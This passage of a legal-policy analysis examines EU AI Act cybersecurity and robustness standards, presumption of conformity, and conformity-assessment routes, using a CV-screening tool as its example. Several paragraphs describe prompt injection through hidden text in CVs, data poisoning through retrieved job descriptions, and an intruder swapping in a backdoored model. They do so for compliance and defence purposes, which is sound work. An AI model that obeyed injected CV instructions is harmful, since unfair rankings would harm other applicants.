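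The European Commission's *General FAQ* still lists accuracy and robustness as separate items in the standardisation request. CEN and CENELEC at first combined them in one document, prEN 18229-2, which Portail Qualité listed as covering both in November 2025. In Portail Qualité's July 2026 data sheet, *AI Act and Standardization*, Part 2 of prEN 18229 instead covers transparency, and Part 3 covers human oversight.

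Accuracy and robustness are now Parts 4 and 5 of prEN 18229. According to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, work on Part 4 began on 4 August 2026. DIN gives the same date for Part 5, and neither entry lists a draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as providing terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector, so it is unlikely to contain accuracy thresholds for recruitment.

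Several catalogues and guides still reflect the old numbering. The German entry for Part 2 has the title "Accuracy and robustness" but a summary about transparency, so anyone who orders that draft from DIN because of its title will probably get a document about transparency. AESIA's robustness guide also names prEN 18229-2 as the forthcoming reference on accuracy and robustness.

Because of the late start, providers will probably have a cybersecurity standard before a robustness standard. prEN 18282 took about nineteen months from the start of the project to enquiry. At the same pace, Parts 4 and 5 would reach enquiry around March 2028, three months after Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment tools. The drafters may be faster if they can reuse work from the old Part 2.

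Working Group 4, which deals with foundational and societal aspects, is writing the standards on accuracy and robustness, while Working Group 5 is responsible for cybersecurity. The two groups will have to agree on which of them covers adversarial training and poisoned feedback loops. Otherwise, providers may face two sets of requirements for the same measure, or none at all.

In the meantime, the recruitment tool's provider can use AESIA's non-binding guide and the published ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks. ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating natural language processing systems, would be more relevant to the accuracy of a tool that reads CVs, but Portail Qualité lists it as still in development.

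### Where ordinary IT security begins

prEN 18282 covers only AI-specific cybersecurity. It leaves the security of the supporting ICT infrastructure to other standards, although its introduction acknowledges that the AI system depends on it. The draft defines conventional cybersecurity simply as "non-AI-specific cybersecurity", which does not help a provider decide where a particular weakness belongs.

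Nolte and colleagues propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with a system that follows rules written by people would remove it. A stolen password would also work against a rule-based system, so it is a conventional problem. An instruction to "rank this applicant first" would have no effect on a program that awards points for listed qualifications, so vulnerability to it is AI-specific.

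The test gives an awkward result for the hidden skills and experience that make up most of the injections Zhang and colleagues found in real CVs. A program that counts keywords would also award points for hidden skills, so under the test the vulnerability might not be AI-specific, even though hidden skills fit the draft's definition of model evasion. Similarly, an altered job description could mislead a keyword program, but it counts as data poisoning under the draft when the tool retrieves it. The test is useful for passwords and servers, but a provider that used it to exclude attacks on the tool's inputs would leave out cases that the draft appears to cover.

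Article 15(5) covers more than AI-specific vulnerabilities. Its first subparagraph requires resilience against people who exploit "system vulnerabilities", and only the later list of attacks is specific to AI. Recital 76 adds that providers should take the underlying ICT infrastructure into account as appropriate. If the tool has no protection against stolen passwords, such as a second login step, its provider may therefore breach Article 15(5) even if the tool has excellent defences against poisoning and evasion.

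The JRC's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023) supports this reading, although it analyses the Commission's proposal rather than the final Act. It concludes that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole, not to each component separately. The provider should carry out a security risk assessment based on the system's design, and combine established security practices with AI-specific controls. A weak model does not necessarily make the system non-compliant, because measures elsewhere in the system may reduce the risk enough. For example, if the tool's model cannot reliably ignore hidden text, the provider could pass it only the text that is visible on the page. But the JRC warns that such measures will not always be enough, and that some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply.

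Nolte and colleagues put more emphasis on the components. They argue that the provider must assess each one separately, because Article 15(5) names training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model. In their view, the provider must then combine the results into an assessment of the whole system. In practice the two approaches are compatible. The provider can test the model's response to hidden text, test the filter that removes it, and then check how often a manipulated CV still gets through.

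For the stolen password, the provider has to look beyond prEN 18282. CVs contain personal data, so Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation requires appropriate technical and organisational security measures. NIS2, the EU directive on the security of networks and information systems, imposes similar duties, but only on certain organisations, mostly medium-sized or large ones in listed sectors. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes NIS2 as the main cybersecurity regulation and includes compliance with it in a checklist for providers, but NIS2 may not apply to a small recruitment software company.

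A single break-in can also involve both kinds of security. If an intruder uses a compromised password only to edit scores in the database, the model is unaffected and conventional controls, such as access limits and logs, must handle this. If the intruder uses the password to replace the model file with a backdoored version, conventional security still covers the login, but the result is model poisoning. The provider would then need the draft's measures for detecting and resolving the attack, because changing the password would not remove the backdoor.

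## What legal benefit the standard would give a provider

A company that follows prEN 18282 today gets guidance but no legal protection. Once the European Commission has cited the finished standard in the Official Journal, a system that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority could still rebut this presumption with evidence, and a provider could still use its own methods instead of the standard.

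### From a finished standard to a presumption

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard and offer it to the Commission, which checks it against the Act and the standardisation request. If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision publishing the standard's reference (its number and title, not its text) in the Official Journal. According to the Commission's summary of the rule in its request, authorities must from then on presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. A provider that applies only some clauses gets the presumption only for the requirements those clauses cover.

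The draft may have difficulty passing the Commission's review. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said its AI Office would carry out the review with support from the Joint Research Centre. Under the reviewers' checklist, a standard should, among other things, leave no room for arbitrary choices, have reproducible tests, and set requirements for the product, not for the competence or resources of the company behind it. Principle 3 of the draft may conflict with this because it allows alternatives to techniques that a provider cannot reasonably attain. What is attainable depends partly on budget and staff, so two companies could apply the same clause differently to the same product.

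The draft's definition of risk could also draw objections. The Commission has already ruled out the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting the Act's quality management requirement, partly because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. The draft's note about harm to an organisation might raise the same objection, unless clause 9.3, whose heading mentions wider risk controls, satisfies the reviewers.

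Annex ZA is the table that matches a harmonised standard's clauses to the legal requirements that the presumption of conformity is meant to cover. For prEN 18282, the table should refer to Article 15(5), not to the paragraphs on accuracy and robustness. It should also show that the standard covers only part of Article 15(5), since the draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. If an intruder got into the recruitment tool with a stolen password, its provider could not defend itself by saying that it had followed prEN 18282.

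The drafters write Annex ZA, but the Commission decides whether to accept the claims in it. The Commission can cite a standard with a restriction that removes the presumption of conformity for part of the standard. Once a standard is cited, the European Parliament or a Member State can formally object that it doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

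### The precedent of EN 18286

Only the quality management standard, EN 18286, has completed this process so far. After the enquiry vote failed in January 2026, the national members voted again on a revised text, and that vote closed on 11 June, according to the standard's entry in the iTeh catalogue. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and had announced its publication in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) by the end of the month. The Commission then cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists 14 October 2026 as the date the standard became applicable following the decision's publication.

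October is therefore when the citation took effect, not the month of publication. The nine months after the enquiry include the Commission's assessment. At the same pace, CEN and CENELEC would adopt prEN 18282 around January 2027 and the Commission would cite it around April, about eight months before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment tools. However, one standard is weak evidence for a forecast, and the Commission could take longer to assess a security standard with contested test criteria.

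EN 18286 is a better precedent for the procedure than for the legal effect. Article 40(1) creates a presumption of conformity for the requirements in Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15) of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. EN 18286 covers quality management, which is in Article 17, in Section 3. The Digital Omnibus on AI added a subparagraph to Article 40(2) that mentions a "presumption of conformity" with both sections, so the legislators seem to assume that a presumption is possible for Section 3 too. prEN 18282 does not depend on this assumption, because Article 15 is in Section 2.

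CEN-CENELEC exaggerated when it announced that EN 18286 "changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work, so a provider can follow it perfectly and still sell a tool that puts anyone who uses hidden text at the top of its ranking.

### Before a market surveillance authority

Suppose that in 2028 a market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems already on the market, asks the recruitment tool's provider how it protects the hiring records from poisoning. This would normally be a national authority. The Digital Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of many systems built on general-purpose models, but only if the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system. The tool's provider bought its model from another firm, so the AI Office would not have exclusive supervision of the tool on this basis.

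Without a cited standard, the provider has to show directly under Article 15(5) that its measures suit the circumstances and the risks. The authority may reply that a competent company would also have searched for backdoors, and no agreed text settles the disagreement. With a cited standard, the provider can use its records to show that it applied the relevant clauses. The authority then has to show that the provider did not in fact apply them, or that the tool falls short of Article 15(5) anyway. It can also attribute the non-compliance to the standard, because Article 79 of the Act lists shortcomings in a harmonised standard as a possible cause.

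The benefit depends on how specific the standard is. If clause 11.9 on acceptance criteria leaves providers to set their own pass marks, a company that lets 20% of manipulated CVs reach the shortlist could show that it had set one, but the authority could still call that pass mark unjustified without disputing the standard. A clause that fixed the test method and threshold would be harder to satisfy but would protect the provider better.

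Article 82 also limits this benefit by letting an authority require a provider to act on a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If applicants discovered a trick that the standard's tests had missed, passing those tests would not excuse the provider from fixing the tool if the authority required it.

If the standard were cited, a provider that applied it would also have less to explain in its technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires this documentation to list the harmonised standards the provider has applied. A provider that has applied none must instead describe in detail how it meets the requirements, and list any other standards and specifications it used.

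Until prEN 18282 is cited, it is one of those other specifications. A provider can use it as a checklist and as some evidence of the state of the art. But the authority does not have to accept that following the draft is sufficient, and the clauses may change before adoption.

### Who has to assess the system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 lets some providers do the assessment themselves, through a procedure called internal control. Others need a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority.

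The standard does not affect this choice for the recruitment tool. Employment is in point 4 of Annex III, and Article 43(2) requires internal control for points 2 to 8, whether or not the provider follows harmonised standards. No outside assessor would therefore check the tool's resistance to poisoning before launch, which makes the later inspection by an authority and the provider's records more important.

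The provider of a biometric system listed in point 1 of Annex III, such as a face recognition system, can choose internal control if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. The provider needs a notified body if the standards do not exist or if it has applied them only in part. If the Commission cites a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess the restricted part.

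prEN 18282 alone probably would not give the biometric provider this choice. Article 43(1) refers to standards used to demonstrate compliance with Section 2 of the chapter, which also covers data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Until there are cited standards for the rest, the provider should expect to need a notified body.

For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the Digital Omnibus states a similar condition explicitly. These systems follow the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, and some of those laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the amended Article 43(3), the manufacturer can use that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. Work on the accuracy and robustness standards began only in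 August 2026, so the set of standards may be incomplete when the rules start to apply to these products in August 2028.

Machinery now follows its own sector's law, the Machinery Regulation. According to recital 42 of the Omnibus, manufacturers can rely on AI Act standards for the matching requirements in that regulation until it has AI standards of its own. If cited, prEN 18282 could therefore be useful to a maker of industrial robots.

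### Other ways to meet the cybersecurity requirement

| Route | Legal effect | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard, Article 40 | Presumption for the requirements covered | prEN 18282 is still a draft |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 42(3) | The system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements | Only for products within that law's scope |
| Cybersecurity certificate, Article 42(2) | Presumption for the requirements the certificate covers | Needs a suitable EU certification scheme |
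| Common specifications, Article 41 | Presumption for the requirements covered | The Commission had no plans for any in February 2026 |
| Provider's own justification | No presumption | The provider has to argue every point itself |

The Cyber Resilience Act offers the broadest legal effect. Under its Article 12, a high-risk AI system within its scope counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes, such as vulnerability handling, meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer takes responsibility for compliance, must also demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

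The new Article 42(3) of the AI Act repeats this rule by reference without changing it. High-risk systems that fall within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and fulfil the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. According to Recital 19 of the Omnibus, the new provision is meant to make the rule more visible and should not affect the relationship between the two laws.

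"Deemed" seems stronger than "presumed". An authority can dispute whether the conditions are met, but if they are, it cannot rebut the resulting compliance. Because of the condition about the declaration, a manufacturer using this route must still address the attacks listed in Article 15(5). A manufacturer that secures its passwords and updates but ignores poisoned training data has not demonstrated the required protection. Recital 77 of the AI Act confirms that the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A manufacturer could use prEN 18282 for this part of the assessment even before the standard is cited in the Official Journal.

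Whether the recruitment tool qualifies depends on how the company delivers it. Software that employers install would normally be a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. A tool that runs entirely on the provider's servers and is opened by recruiters in a browser probably would not. If the tool is covered, the company has to comply with that law anyway, so the extra work is mostly AI-specific. As adopted in 2024, the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after Article 15 starts to apply to the tool.

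Certification under Article 42(2) works more like a harmonised standard. A certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act creates a presumption of compliance, but only for the cybersecurity requirements it covers, and only if the Official Journal has published the scheme's reference. The first of these schemes, EUCC, tests ICT products against the Common Criteria, a general framework for evaluating product security. Such a certificate might provide little evidence about whether a language model obeys instructions in a CV, even if it provides a lot about the security of a chip.

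Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission adopts. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act, shows that the Omnibus left their definition unchanged. Under Article 41, the Commission can adopt them if, for example, the standards organisations miss their deadline and no citation is likely within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have missed two deadlines, but a citation of prEN 18282 in 2027 is still plausible. Common specifications also bind providers more tightly than a standard does, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

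In February 2026, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards, and that it would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate. In October it proposed a new regulation on standardisation, which would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications as a fallback and would allow interim documents to support conformity while a full standard is being prepared. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the Commission expects the changes to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so a provider preparing for December 2027 should not count on them.

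For now, the recruitment company's realistic option is to justify its own security measures, using the draft as a guide. This is lawful, and the tool would go through the same internal control procedure as it would under a harmonised standard. The company does not get the presumption of conformity, but it can choose defences that may suit CVs better than those in a general standard.

### Private drafting, paid access and closed meetings

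The presumption of conformity gives legal force to a text that private organisations write. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate the AI standards work and that the Commission does too little to make it open and accountable. The Commission replied that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. It also cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

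The survey is weak evidence against the complaint. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, and the complainant had asked for disclosure of those clients. In the same reply, the Commission acknowledged that it has no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed them.

The Commission has some control over the standard because it can refuse to cite it. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice treated a harmonised standard as part of EU law, partly because the Commission supervises the process. Seven Commission officials now observe the AI committee, and the Commission has already demanded improvements to the cybersecurity draft. But it says it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. Article 15(5) requires only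 "appropriate" solutions, so a good deal of what matters to applicants will be technical content of this kind.

Two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. In its March 2024 judgment in *Public.Resource.Org*, the Court ruled for disclosure because such standards form part of EU law. It did not order standards bodies to stop selling such standards, and iTeh still sells EN 18286.

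The Commission accepts that it must disclose cited standards on request, but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference is published. On that view, anyone can now request EN 18286, but nobody has a right to a free copy of prEN 18282. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, since a draft creates no presumption of conformity. But it is inconvenient for providers, who need the text most while designing their systems. A software company can afford DIN's price, but the price is a bigger obstacle for an applicant or a small campaign group that wants to check what the standard requires.

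The October proposal would write free access into law and create dedicated repositories for standards developed under EU law, according to EUbusiness. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal's publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology. One objection to free access is that sales help pay for drafting, so the standards bodies would need to replace some of that income.

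Access to finished standards would not make the drafting process public. CEN-CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the participating bodies, and its code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what. The Commission argued that releasing preparatory material would harm the organisations' commercial interests. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards, not on whether the public interest also justifies releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

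The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the summary in European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions are not binding and do not affect the presumption of conformity that a cited standard creates.

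The Commission also defends the process by noting that anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but the shortened approval procedure for prEN 18282 may postpone those comments to the next edition.
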